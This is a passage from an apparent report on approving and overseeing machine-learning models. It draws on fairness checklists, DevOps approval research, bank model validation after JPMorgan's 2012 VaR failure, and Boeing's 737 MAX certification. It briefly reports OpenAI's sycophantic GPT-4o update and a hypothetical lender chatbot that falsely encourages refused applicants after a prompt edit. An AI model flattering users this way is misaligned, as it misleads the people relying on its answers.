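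Others feared that a checklist would turn fairness into paperwork. One said that a requirement to meet a certain number of criteria would be easy to game. Madaio and colleagues therefore set no fixed thresholds and instead asked teams to "scrutinize" their plans for possible harms to different groups. But the value of such an open-ended item depends on how well the team discusses it. A data scientist interviewed for *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML* (2024) said that "unless fairness comes as a requirement, we don't do it." Seven participants in that study said practitioners often have no incentive to discuss such questions.

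Requiring fairness testing is not enough if nobody can do the work. Deng and colleagues describe studies in finance, healthcare and human resources in which organisations formally required fairness testing but rarely gave it systematic support or assigned people with the right expertise. A checklist would make the requirement more visible, but it wouldn't provide the missing expertise.

Madaio and colleagues planned pilot studies but had not measured whether their checklist changed any product. For a 2024 follow-up, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues asked 13 practitioners how they would adapt the checklist to their own systems. Only three had used it before. Adapting it took considerable work, which employers tended not to value, and it was unclear who should own the result, but the process could help a team agree on what it meant by fairness. None of this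 shows whether the models got fairer, and no published trial seems to have compared machine-learning teams with and without such a checklist.

The best large-scale measurement comes from research papers. Authors who submit to major language-processing conferences must answer 23 questions on topics such as risks, data and experiments. Jinnath and Zhao's *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) analysed all 73,922 answers that the 2025 EMNLP conference published for its accepted papers. It classed 53% of main-track authors as dismissing the potential risks of their work. Authors who answer no to a question are supposed to explain why, but about 45% of the explanations checked were missing or had ten words or fewer.

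Word count is a crude test of an explanation, because "We did not use human participants" is adequate in six words. Contradictory answers are harder to excuse. In 281 of 1,809 main-track papers, authors said that a group of questions did not apply and then answered yes to a question within it, for example by reporting that they had documented data they said they did not have. Jinnath and Zhao believe that the authors knew their answers would become public, so the prospect of publicity didn't make them careful. They suggest that the form should disable questions that no longer apply. That would remove the contradictions without making anyone think harder, and readers would lose a useful sign of carelessness.

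A conference paper differs from a deployed model, and researchers may see the form as one more hurdle before a deadline. Many product teams probably see a launch checklist the same way.

### Approval boards in software delivery

Many companies require approval for ordinary software changes too. Traditionally, developers submit each planned change to a manager or a change advisory board outside the team, and the board may meet only once a week. The main alternative is peer review, in which another developer reads the code before it goes live.

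DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now owned by Google, regularly surveys people who work in software. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim used about 23,000 responses from four years of surveys to examine how approval procedures were related to how well teams delivered software. Teams that needed outside approval released less often and took longer to get a change to users and to restore service after a failure. Their changes failed about as often as other teams'. Forsgren and colleagues concluded that outside approval was worse than having no approval process. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no clear relationship with performance. In its 2019 report, DORA found that organisations with a formal outside approval process were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers.

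Waiting for a weekly meeting takes time, so the finding on speed is easy to believe. The finding on failures is more doubtful because companies don't adopt approval boards at random. A company may set one up after a series of bad outages, or because it runs an old banking system in which a small change can break many other things.

An invented example shows how a useful board could look useless. Suppose that, without a board, 20% of changes to complicated systems would fail and 10% of changes to simple ones. Only companies with complicated systems set up boards, and the boards cut their failure rate in half. A survey would then find:

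- with a board: 20% × 0.5 = 10% of changes fail
- without a board: 10% of changes fail

A researcher comparing companies with and without approval boards may see no difference even if the boards prevent half of all failures. A researcher using a survey may also credit the boards with reliability that comes from better testing, if companies that set up boards are more careful in general.

Statistical adjustment helps only with differences that the survey measured. The same respondents also describe both the approval process and the results, so a developer who is fed up with the board may rate the whole company more harshly. A company with many teams could get a better answer by using the Norwegian hospitals' method. It could drop the board for a few randomly chosen teams at a time and compare their failures with those of teams that still have it.

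Even a perfect estimate would leave out much of what matters for machine learning. DORA counts changes that disrupt a service or need an urgent fix, but a credit model that wrongly refuses young applicants can run for years without either problem. The survey also gives a rare disaster no more weight than a minor outage, although some boards exist mainly to prevent disasters. One argument against outside approval does apply to machine learning. When approval is slow, teams save up changes and submit them together, and a large bundle is harder to check. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update combined changes that had each looked fine separately.

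The spread of AI coding tools puts more pressure on reviewers. In DORA's 2024 report, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with slightly faster code reviews but an estimated 7.2% drop in delivery stability. DORA suggested that AI might be leading developers to make larger changes. In the 2025 report, based on nearly 5,000 responses, greater AI use was associated with faster delivery but still with more instability. These are also correlations, and coding tools have improved so much since then that the figures may already be out of date. Still, if developers produce three times as much code and the number of reviewers stays the same, each reviewer has to read faster, get help from software or let some changes through unread.

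### Whether the software enforces a refusal

A refusal by a board stops a model only if someone enforces it, and the software that puts models into use can do this automatically. Dataiku sells a platform on which companies build, approve and deploy models. Dataiku's *Deployment Governance policies* lists three settings, which an administrator chooses separately for each infrastructure, meaning each environment in which the company runs its models:

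| Setting | What happens to an unapproved model |
|---|---|
| Prevent | The software blocks it and displays an error |
| Warn | The software asks the user to confirm, then deploys it |
| Always deploy | The software deploys it without checking for an approval |

"Always deploy" is the default. Suppose the lender's head of consumer lending rejects the credit model, and an engineer tries to deploy it anyway. The first setting blocks the deployment, the second requires an extra click, and under the third the engineer may not even learn about the rejection. The approval record shows the same rejection in all three cases. To find out whether the lender's sign-off is binding, an auditor should therefore check the setting and who can change it. The auditor should check every environment, because the software might block a model in one and allow it in another.

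According to Dataiku's *Concept*, which explains the platform's sign-offs, feedback from IT, risk and business staff is optional, and the deployment software takes only the final approval into account. In one of its examples, the user can request final approval when IT has replied but two other departments haven't. This arrangement has one accountable owner and several advisers, so the risk department has no veto, though a company may think it does.

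Companies can also block deployments automatically. Dataiku's *Tutorial* describes quality checks that can prevent a deployment while sufficiently serious problems remain unresolved. At the lender, such a check could compare the cut-off in the live software with the one in the test report, but it couldn't establish whether lending to students was a good idea.

A default doesn't show which setting customers use, and a bank would probably choose a stricter one. Leniency is also reasonable in an emergency. If a live model starts refusing every applicant at two in the morning, the lender needs to replace it even if no approver is available. But a company can write an exception for emergencies and still require approval the rest of the time.

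### Signing at the top of the form

For several years, companies appeared to be able to get more honest answers on forms by moving the signature to the top. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported three experiments in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-Reports in Comparison to Signing at the End*. In one, people solved puzzles for money and then reported their own scores on a form like a tax return. Among those who signed at the top before filling it in, 37% cheated, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. In a field experiment with a car insurer, customers who signed first reported driving about 2,400 miles more than those who signed last, which suggested greater honesty because higher mileage could raise their premiums. Their explanation was that signing first reminds people of their standards before they have a chance to lie. Some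 government agencies changed their forms.

Signing first made no difference to dishonesty in six later experiments, which Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020) reported in *Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty*. The team included all five of the original researchers. Five of the experiments were further tests of the idea, with 4,559 people in total. The sixth repeated the original puzzle experiment with 1,235 people, about twelve times as many as the first time.

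They had also noticed that the two groups' cars in the insurance data had very different mileages before the experiment began, which random assignment should have prevented. In August 2021 the research blog Data Colada showed that somebody had fabricated data in that experiment. For instance, the distances driven were spread almost evenly between zero and 50,000 miles, with about as many customers driving 40,000 miles as 10,000, a pattern that real drivers do not produce. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month.

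So there is no good reason to expect that putting the signature at the top of the form makes sign-offs more honest. The failed result is much weaker evidence about whether signing has any effect at all, because its main comparison was between two positions for the signature. The experiments also tested whether people lie about facts they know. An approver who signs "I am satisfied that this model is safe" after skimming a summary may be sincere. The problem is that they haven't read the test results, and a signature can't fix that wherever it goes on the form.

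### When people expect to explain themselves

A signature may still matter because it makes people expect to answer for what they signed. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments on this expectation in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and found that it sometimes makes people think more carefully, sometimes has no effect and sometimes makes their judgement worse.

It matters when people learn that they will have to justify a judgment. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), Philip Tetlock had people read the evidence in a murder case, some starting with the evidence against the defendant and others with the evidence for the defendant. People who did not expect to justify their opinion were swayed by whatever they read first. The order made no difference to people who were told before reading that they would have to justify their opinion.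 If they were told only after reading, the order mattered as much as it did for people with no duty to explain, because they had already taken in the evidence carelessly and could not undo that by wanting to be careful.

Reading a model's file is similar. The file usually opens with a summary that starts with good news, while the information about students is in an appendix. Reviewers who learn only when they sign that a committee may question them have already read the file carelessly.

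Lerner and Tetlock describe a different problem when people have to justify a position they have already committed to. People tend to defend the position by looking for arguments in its favour, and may end up more convinced of it. Those who don't yet have an opinion but know what their audience thinks often adopt the audience's view because that is easier. A reviewer at the lender who knows that the executives want to launch in March might do the same.

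The best results came when people learned they would have to explain their decision before they had formed an opinion, and did not know their audience's views. It also helped if the audience cared about accuracy, was reasonably well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, and was more interested in how they reached the decision than in how it turned out. Judging people only by results can make them cling to a failing decision, because dropping it means admitting the mistake. A signer who mainly fears personal liability faces much the same pressure.

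More effort does not always improve judgement, though. Accountable people may try so hard to use all the information they have that they give weight to irrelevant details and too little to the useful evidence. Trying harder also does little for a person who lacks the necessary knowledge.

These findings suggest that when the lender assigns a reviewer, and before it sends the file, it should tell them that an informed person will ask how they tested the model and what would have changed their mind. The reviewer should write down a provisional opinion before hearing what the head of consumer lending wants. The questioner should not mention the launch date and should ask the same questions about approvals and refusals, since a reviewer who has to justify only refusals will soon learn to approve. Usually, reviewers hear the launch plan first and learn that they are responsible only when they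 are asked to sign.

Someone who has signed for a model has a reason to defend that decision, so they may be the wrong person to decide whether the model should stay in use if complaints come in after launch. They know the most about the original decision and should have to explain it, but a colleague who didn't sign has less at stake when reviewing the new evidence.

Most of the experiments behind this advice took place in laboratories, often with students who made one judgement for a stranger they would never see again. A model reviewer has a career, a manager and colleagues who remember the last refusal, and can often guess what the audience wants. This probably makes conformity more common in companies than in the laboratory. A company could test the timing quite cheaply by giving reviewers the same faulty model file. It would tell half of them that they will be questioned before they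 read the file and the other half just before they sign, then count how many in each group find the fault.

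## Independent validation of models in banks

Reviewers tend to judge best when they know from the start that an informed person will question them. Large US banks come close to this arrangement. Their validators test models that colleagues built, and government examiners can ask what the validators found and what the bank did about it. Supervisors set out their expectations in the 2011 guidance SR 11-7, which they replaced in April 2026 with a looser text, SR 26-2. In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 appeared, reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a risk model that they knew was prone to error. Two investigations later reconstructed how that happened.

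### One model, from inventory to audit

Suppose a large US bank buys the lender and takes over its credit model. The 2011 guidance describes the steps the model should go through and who acts at each. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) reproduces the text for the banks that the agency supervises.

The consumer lending unit becomes the model's owner, which makes it accountable for how the model performs and how staff use it. It first reports the model to whoever keeps the bank's central inventory. The inventory entry covers the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, the people responsible, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid. If the unit builds a version for students that differs enough to need its own validation, that version gets its own entry.

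Next, the bank decides how much scrutiny the model needs. Under the 2026 guidance, this depends on the model's purpose, its exposure (such as the size of the loan portfolio that relies on it), and its inherent risk, which rises with complexity and poor data. A model used to decide on $2 billion of loans would get a full review. The bank might only list a model that forecasts how many customers will visit a branch, and check from time to time that it has not become more important.

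The developers then test the model and document their work. They have to state its purpose, show that the data suit that purpose, and try extreme inputs to find where the model stops working. Their tests should cover every product the bank intends to use it for. Once the owner has written "loans to students" in the statement of purpose, the developers can't truthfully claim to meet this standard with 120 student loans.

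The model then goes to independent validators, who did not build it, will not use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. They examine its design and data, and they check whether the data represent the customers the bank plans to serve, which the supervisors considered especially important for a new product. They also compare its predictions with what happened. The lender's engineers did this with a holdout sample, meaning past loans they had kept out of training. A back-test uses loans from a period that the developers did not use at all, and the supervisors did not accept a holdout test as a substitute for it. If all the borrowers lived through the same five good years, for example, a holdout sample cannot show how the model performs in a recession.

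A back-test of this model takes at least a year because the model predicts default within a year. The supervisors therefore also recommended early-warning measures. The bank could count how many new borrowers miss their first payment, and would know within weeks if students did so unusually often.

After validation, the bank can approve the model, restrict it or reject it. If the validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model until it has fixed them, or should use it only under very tight constraints. It should reject a model whose faults are too severe to fix. For the credit model, the bank could sensibly require staff to decide on all students. Each bank chooses whether a person, a committee or both control how models are used, but whoever does this should have the authority to restrict a model's use. They may also grant a temporary exception to the usual validation,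 subject to controls such as a deadline for finishing it.

Once the model is live, the bank monitors it and reviews it at least once a year. Overrides, the cases in which staff reverse the model's decision, are useful evidence. If loan officers approve 300 applicants whom the model rejected and only 2% of them default, the model is probably rejecting good borrowers, and the validators should find out why.

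Internal auditors check the process without repeating the validation. They look for models missing from the inventory, late validations and limits that staff ignore. They also assess whether the validators have the skills and rank to do their job, and they report to the board. An auditor who has helped to validate models should not assess the whole system.

In principle, this process gives the bank several chances to catch the problem with students. But the guidance describes good practice, and a bank can complete every step without changing a model.

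### Effective challenge

Supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for a review that can get a model changed. In the 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies require reviewers to have expertise, independence and organisational standing. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) described much the same requirements as competence, incentives and influence.

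A validator without expertise won't see that 120 student loans are too few. One whose bonus depends on lending volume may notice the problem but keep quiet. If the validator reports it but lacks standing, the bank will launch the campaign anyway.

Putting validators in a separate department does not guarantee their independence. In 2011 the supervisors wanted to judge independence by what validators did and what resulted, and they suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. They also allowed developers to do some of the testing, as long as an independent person reviewed it critically and did further work. They said validators' standing comes from formal authority, rank and the support of senior managers. One sign of that standing is a pattern of cases in which the bank changed a model, or how it used one, because of a validation.

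The supervisors were wary of relying on the people who use a model. Users know the business and can ask good questions, but they rarely complain about errors in their favour. A trader will dispute a model that overstates a portfolio's risk but may never mention one that understates it.

The share of validators' conditions that model owners meet on time might be a better measure of validators' influence than the number of models they get rejected, restricted or changed. If owners miss deadlines and keep using their models, the validators have little influence, whatever authority the policy gives them. Rejection rates are harder to interpret, since developers may fix faults before a strict validator sees them. Neither version of the guidance includes figures on rejections, restrictions or changes, or a request that banks publish them, so an outsider who reads both cannot tell whether validators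 typically reject one model in ten or one in a thousand.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

JPMorgan's chief investment office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. By the start of 2012, its London traders held a very large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default on their debts. The bank limited the portfolio's value at risk, or VaR. A one-day VaR of $100 million at 95% confidence means the bank expects to lose more than $100 million on only one trading day in twenty.

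The following account relies mainly on two 2013 reports, one by JPMorgan's management task force and the other, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

In January 2012 the traders' growing positions pushed the investment office over its VaR limit and the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The chief executive and the chief risk officer temporarily raised the bank's limit to $140 million. The office was already preparing a new VaR model. A senior trader had asked for it because he thought the existing model overstated the portfolio's risk, and the modeller who built it reported to him. Wanting a replacement was not improper in itself, since the office's risk managers also expected the new model to be more accurate. But the traders had commissioned the model that would be used to check whether they were over their own limit.

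JPMorgan's Model Review Group belonged to the bank's risk organisation, not to the investment office. Its reviewers found that the model ran on a chain of Excel spreadsheets and that someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next, a process they called "error prone". They accepted a back-test that covered only some of the trading days in a two-month period, after the modeller told them that the office lacked the data for a longer one. Shortly before approval, they discovered that one step in the calculation used a pricing program they had never reviewed.

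On January 23 the trader told the modeller by email to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the task force as finding some evidence that the reviewers sped up because of this pressure and might have become more willing to overlook the operational flaws.

The reviewers approved the model on January 30 and let the office use it for the previous trading day, January 27. Their action plan required the office to automate the calculation. According to the task force, the reviewers had no basis for believing that the office could do this on schedule, and neither they nor the office's risk managers checked whether it had. The office never did, and the modeller kept running the spreadsheets himself, with frequent changes to the formulas and few controls.

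The investment office's VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach. By the end of March, the traders had increased the portfolio's face value from $51 billion to $157 billion. In April JPMorgan told investors that the office's average VaR for the quarter had been $67 million. On May 10 it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

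### The spreadsheet error

After the bank had abandoned the model, its staff found a mistake in a formula. The spreadsheet was supposed to measure how much a default rate had changed by dividing the difference between the old and new rates by their average. It divided by their sum. Suppose the rate for one company rises from 2.0% to 2.2%:

- intended: 0.2 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 9.5%
- actual: 0.2 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the formula halved every change. A model that halves every past movement will also roughly halve its loss estimates for a simple position, and therefore its VaR.

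The evidence doesn't show that the error caused the whole fall from $132 million to $66 million, since the new method was meant to produce a lower figure even without mistakes. The task force could not establish how far the error lowered VaR, whether it affected every instrument, or when someone introduced it. If someone introduced it in one of the later formula changes, even a perfect review in January would have missed it. Automating the calculation, with controls on who could change it, would have made such a mistake less likely and easier to find. The supervisors had warned banks in the 2011 guidance that spreadsheets were prone to model risk.

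The error also contributed to the losses only indirectly. The traders lost the money on their positions, and the understated VaR removed one obstacle to enlarging them. According to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), the bank's report put part of the blame on the error. A correct figure might not have stopped the traders. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and managers who tolerated those could have tolerated another or raised the limit again. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of slides from that July, JPMorgan Chase called the office's judgement and execution poor and acknowledged that scrutiny had not kept pace with the portfolio.

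### What the reviewers lacked

Effective challenge requires expertise, independence and standing, and the reviewers mainly lacked standing. They had enough expertise to see that the spreadsheets were dangerous, although a stronger group would have insisted on a longer back-test. They were also fairly independent, since they didn't work for the traders. But when they asked for automation, the investment office got its approval before doing the work, then never did it and faced no consequences.

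The reviewers had the formal authority to refuse approval and did not use it, but a reviewer also needs to believe that senior managers will back a refusal. Refusing in late January would have left the office over its limit, with the temporary increase about to expire. The Senate investigators found that the bank's examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had received notice of the breach and the new model and had not followed up at the time, so the reviewers had no help from the regulator either.

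Independence also failed after approval, because the modeller operated the model whose results determined how much his superior could trade. The task force criticised the office's risk managers for being too passive and seeing themselves mainly as consumers of the model.

An expiry date would have been a simple remedy. The reviewers could have approved the model for 30 days, after which the bank's systems would return to the old one unless the office had automated the calculation. To keep the new model without finishing that work, the traders would have had to ask for more time, and a senior manager would have had to grant it. Under the action plan, the office could keep using the model without doing anything. An expiry date would also suit machine-learning models that a company releases with unfinished work, because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering to check.

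### What changed in April 2026

The new guidance keeps effective challenge but relaxes much of what surrounded it.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | All, in proportion to their size and use of models; the FDIC's version mostly spares those under $1 billion in assets | Mainly those above $30 billion in assets |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand its workings and limits | "Adequate" |
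| Validation before first use | Rigour in line with the risk; no use, or very tight constraints, if validators find significant deficiencies | "Generally" before first use |
| Exceptions | Temporary, with controls such as deadlines and limits on use | Allowed for reasons such as urgent business need, with people informed and suitable controls |
| Later reviews | At least once a year | As often as the model warrants |
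| Enforcement | Examiners could criticise a bank for falling short | No criticism for non-compliance with the guidance |

The OCC announced the change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), citing supervisory experience, industry feedback and recent advances in modelling. It argued that a practice that suits one bank may be wrong for another. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the agencies also wanted to reduce unnecessary burden, and that many people had found the 2011 text too prescriptive yet unclear in important places. Examiners had long treated that text as if it were law.

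This is a reasonable complaint. If an examiner can criticise a bank for a missing document on a trivial model, validators will spend time on that document they could have spent on the credit model. The new text lets a bank do little more than list and monitor its least important models. But the OCC's bulletin includes no estimate of the burden it was removing or of how many faulty models the old requirements had caught, so readers cannot weigh one against the other.

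The provision on urgent need looks riskier in light of JPMorgan's experience, because a trading office that has exceeded its risk limit urgently needs a model that shows less risk. Under the 2026 guidance, a bank in that position should think harder about the model's limitations, inform the people concerned and choose controls, such as closer monitoring. But the agencies dropped the 2011 text's reference to a timeline for completing the validation, the control that would have mattered most at JPMorgan. They also left out the explicit instruction to reject a model whose faults the bank cannot fix.

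The new rule on enforcement weakens the examiners as a forum in Bovens's sense. They can still ask why nobody validated a model, but they can't criticise the bank merely for departing from the guidance. They can act if poor management of model risk has led to a violation of the law or to "unsafe or unsound practices", but this is harder to show before a loss than after one. If validators could once warn colleagues that an examiner would object, that warning now carries less weight, and validators probably have less standing as a result.

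The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has raised a broader version of this worry. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senator urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate supervisory criticism, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI.

### Separate guidance for AI

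The 2026 guidance covers the credit model but not a chatbot that explains refusals to applicants, because the agencies excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The agencies told banks to choose controls for such tools through their general risk management, and promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI.

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers to sort out many of the concerns, especially about agents. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* is more sympathetic. It says the old guidance addressed the danger of using bad models, while the new guidance recognises that not using models is also risky. It still finds a gap in governance, and attributes the exclusion to how fast the technology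 is changing. That is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but a weaker reason to exclude these systems from a text that is mostly about principles, since a chatbot also needs a reviewer with expertise, independence and standing.

Separate guidance has since begun to appear, much of it for examiners. In June, PYMNTS (2026) reported in *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* that regulators had started to ask banks about AI during routine examinations. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examining AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise many small banks, so this material may partly fill the gap left by the $30 billion threshold. Harker (2026) argued the same month, in *Bank examiners already have a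 good template for regulating AI*, that federal guidance had stopped short of rules for banks' AI but that examiners already had tools they could use.

The OCC (2026) also gave its examiners a framework for what it calls "Super Intelligence", including agents. It applies to ordinary business such as credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. It has sections on documentation, independent challenge and extending model risk management, and a method for sorting systems into risk tiers. The framework thus restores much of the validation sequence for systems that the April text left out. By October, banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain the risks of AI, according to six people cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

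Validators will find parts of the old method hard to apply. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* describes an OCC report that lists a lack of explainability among the problems of advanced AI and notes that the industry's approaches to validating it are still evolving. A validator can wait a year and count the defaults to check the credit model, but for the chatbot they must first decide what counts as a wrong answer and then find a way to check thousands of different conversations. If the bank bought the chatbot from a vendor, the validator may also lack access to its code or training data.

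## Safety-critical software: when the approved document no longer matches the system

Even a good validator approves a model only as it stood on the day of the review. The lender's sign-off covers version 2.1 of the credit model, with a 5% cut-off, for people who have borrowed before. If the lender changes any of these, the signature stays on file, but the signer has never examined the system now in use.

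### How an approval goes out of date

Suppose the engineers retrain the credit model on newer loans, and the old and new versions each misjudge 5% of 50,000 applicants. Their accuracy is the same, but if they make different mistakes, they can disagree on up to 10% of applicants, or 5,000 people. An approver who checked whether the old version treated young applicants fairly doesn't know how the new one treats those 5,000.

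A model's results can also go wrong when nobody has changed the model. If a credit bureau starts counting student loans as debt, a model trained on the old debt figures receives numbers calculated differently. The English health service had a problem with the inputs to QRISK2, a calculator that doctors use to estimate the risk of heart disease. Software matched medical codes to the calculator incorrectly, so clinicians had to review seven years' worth of wrongly scored patients, according to Oskrochi (2025) in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. Such faults are easy to miss because, as Nirujan and colleagues point out, a model's predictions can get worse after the incoming data change while the usual system measures, such as memory use, stay normal.

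A few new words can be enough to make a chatbot no longer match its approved document. If product staff add "be encouraging" to the prompt, the standing instructions for the lender's chatbot, the chatbot may start telling refused applicants that they will probably succeed next time. A team may not think of a prompt edit as a change to the system because it takes only a minute, but OpenAI used one to reduce GPT-4o's flattery overnight. The chatbot's supplier might also replace the underlying model without telling the lender.

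The student campaign requires no technical change. The lender would find retraining and prompt edits in its own records, if it keeps them, but could easily miss a supplier's update or a new kind of applicant.

### The software on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's engineers knew what they had changed on the 737 MAX, and their managers had approved it, but the documents the regulator relied on fell out of date.

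In 2011 Boeing decided to update its 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. It mounted larger engines further forward and higher, which affected how the plane handled. In some steep manoeuvres, pilots felt the control column slacken in a way that US rules do not allow. To fix this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

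A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a faulty sensor gave a falsely high reading of the angle of attack, and the flight-control software MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Most of the details below come from two official investigations. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a group of specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, wrote *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

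### The original safety assessment

Boeing first designed MCAS to act only at high speed, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. According to the Indonesian accident report, quoted by AirInsight, Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS acted by mistake and rated this failure as "Major" in normal flight, a level that did not require more rigorous analysis.

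Outside normal flight, Boeing rated the failure as hazardous, so its probability could be no higher than one in ten million. Boeing's calculation included a one-in-a-thousand chance that the plane would be in those conditions at all. On that basis, a one-in-10,000 chance of failure would be low enough:

0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing test flights and that using it this way was not standard industry practice.

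In the assessment, Boeing also assumed, following FAA guidance for test flights, that a pilot would notice a malfunction within one second and respond within another three. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could handle. The review team found no studies supporting the FAA's figures and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took much longer.

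Boeing had its own evidence against the assumption about how quickly pilots would react. In a simulator in November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in internal documents but never told the FAA, and no rule specifically required it to.

### More power for MCAS

In early 2016 test pilots found that the plane handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the stabilizer from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so a single mistaken activation that would have reached the old limit in about two seconds could now continue for about nine. A pilot could counteract it, but MCAS could then start again.

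Boeing's programme leaders approved the redesign on the morning of March 30, 2016. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot emailed an FAA official asking permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it. The chief project engineer later told the committee's staff that when he approved MCAS, he had not known that it relied on a single sensor or could act repeatedly.

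| Group | What it knew about the redesign |
|---|---|
| Boeing's programme leaders | They approved it |
| FAA flight-test staff | They knew that MCAS could now act in more conditions |
| FAA certification engineers | Boeing did not point out the change to them |
| FAA official who approved the manual | Nobody told them |
| Airline pilots | Their manual did not explain MCAS |

The table draws partly on a timeline by the transport department's inspector general, which Insurance Journal (2020) reported. It helps to reconcile Boeing's account with the investigators'. Boeing says it told regulators about the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff saw the new version on test flights. The investigators say the FAA did not understand MCAS. Both can be right, because the FAA employees who knew about the change were not the ones assessing its dangers.

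Some Boeing staff had also wanted to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. According to a June 2013 email, they worried that presenting it as new could lead to "greater certification and training impact", so they planned to call it MCAS internally but describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function. That description was technically accurate, but no commercial aircraft had used MCAS before. The FAA and Boeing later produced 88 papers on particular certification issues for the 737 MAX, none of them specifically about MCAS.

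### Boeing employees as the FAA's approvers

The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees do certification work on its behalf. One of these employees at Boeing agreed to the plan for describing MCAS. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing.

The FAA at first kept control of two safety assessments that covered MCAS because it judged them important enough to check itself. It gave up that check shortly before the deadline. In December 2016 it accepted one assessment and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time authorised Boeing to approve the corrected version.

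The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, while Boeing's own certification organisation had about 1,500. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers. Most aviation authorities delegate certification work, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not object to this provided the regulator stays closely involved. However, it found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. These employees also had to try to resolve difficulties within Boeing before involving the FAA's experts.

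In Bovens's terms, the FAA was still the forum and could question Boeing and refuse the certificate. But its engineers couldn't ask why MCAS needed four times as much power if they didn't know its power had been increased.

### What the documents said at the time of the crashes

When the planes crashed, the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment still did not describe MCAS's use at low speeds. Boeing had also split its description of the software among several documents, most of them revisions of papers for the previous 737. The review team concluded that FAA staff could not have learned from the submitted documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

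Boeing had a more accurate internal engineering record, which it revised as late as June 2018. This record contained both the new limit of 2.5 degrees and the ten-second simulator result. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, without the detailed assumptions that Boeing kept in such records.

The outdated documents did not clearly break the rules. After the first crash, FAA staff drafted a review that found gaps in what Boeing had told them but no "noncompliances". In 2021, the Department of Transportation OIG likewise concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had badly misunderstood MCAS. This suggests that enforcing the paperwork more strictly may not prevent such failures.

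Part of the problem was the rule for updating an approved aircraft, which lets a manufacturer reassess only the parts a change affects. The review team found that this approach worked for individual changes but did not adequately cover their combined effects. The inspector general's office recommended changing the rule, and its website still lists that recommendation as open.

### Separating the design from the documents

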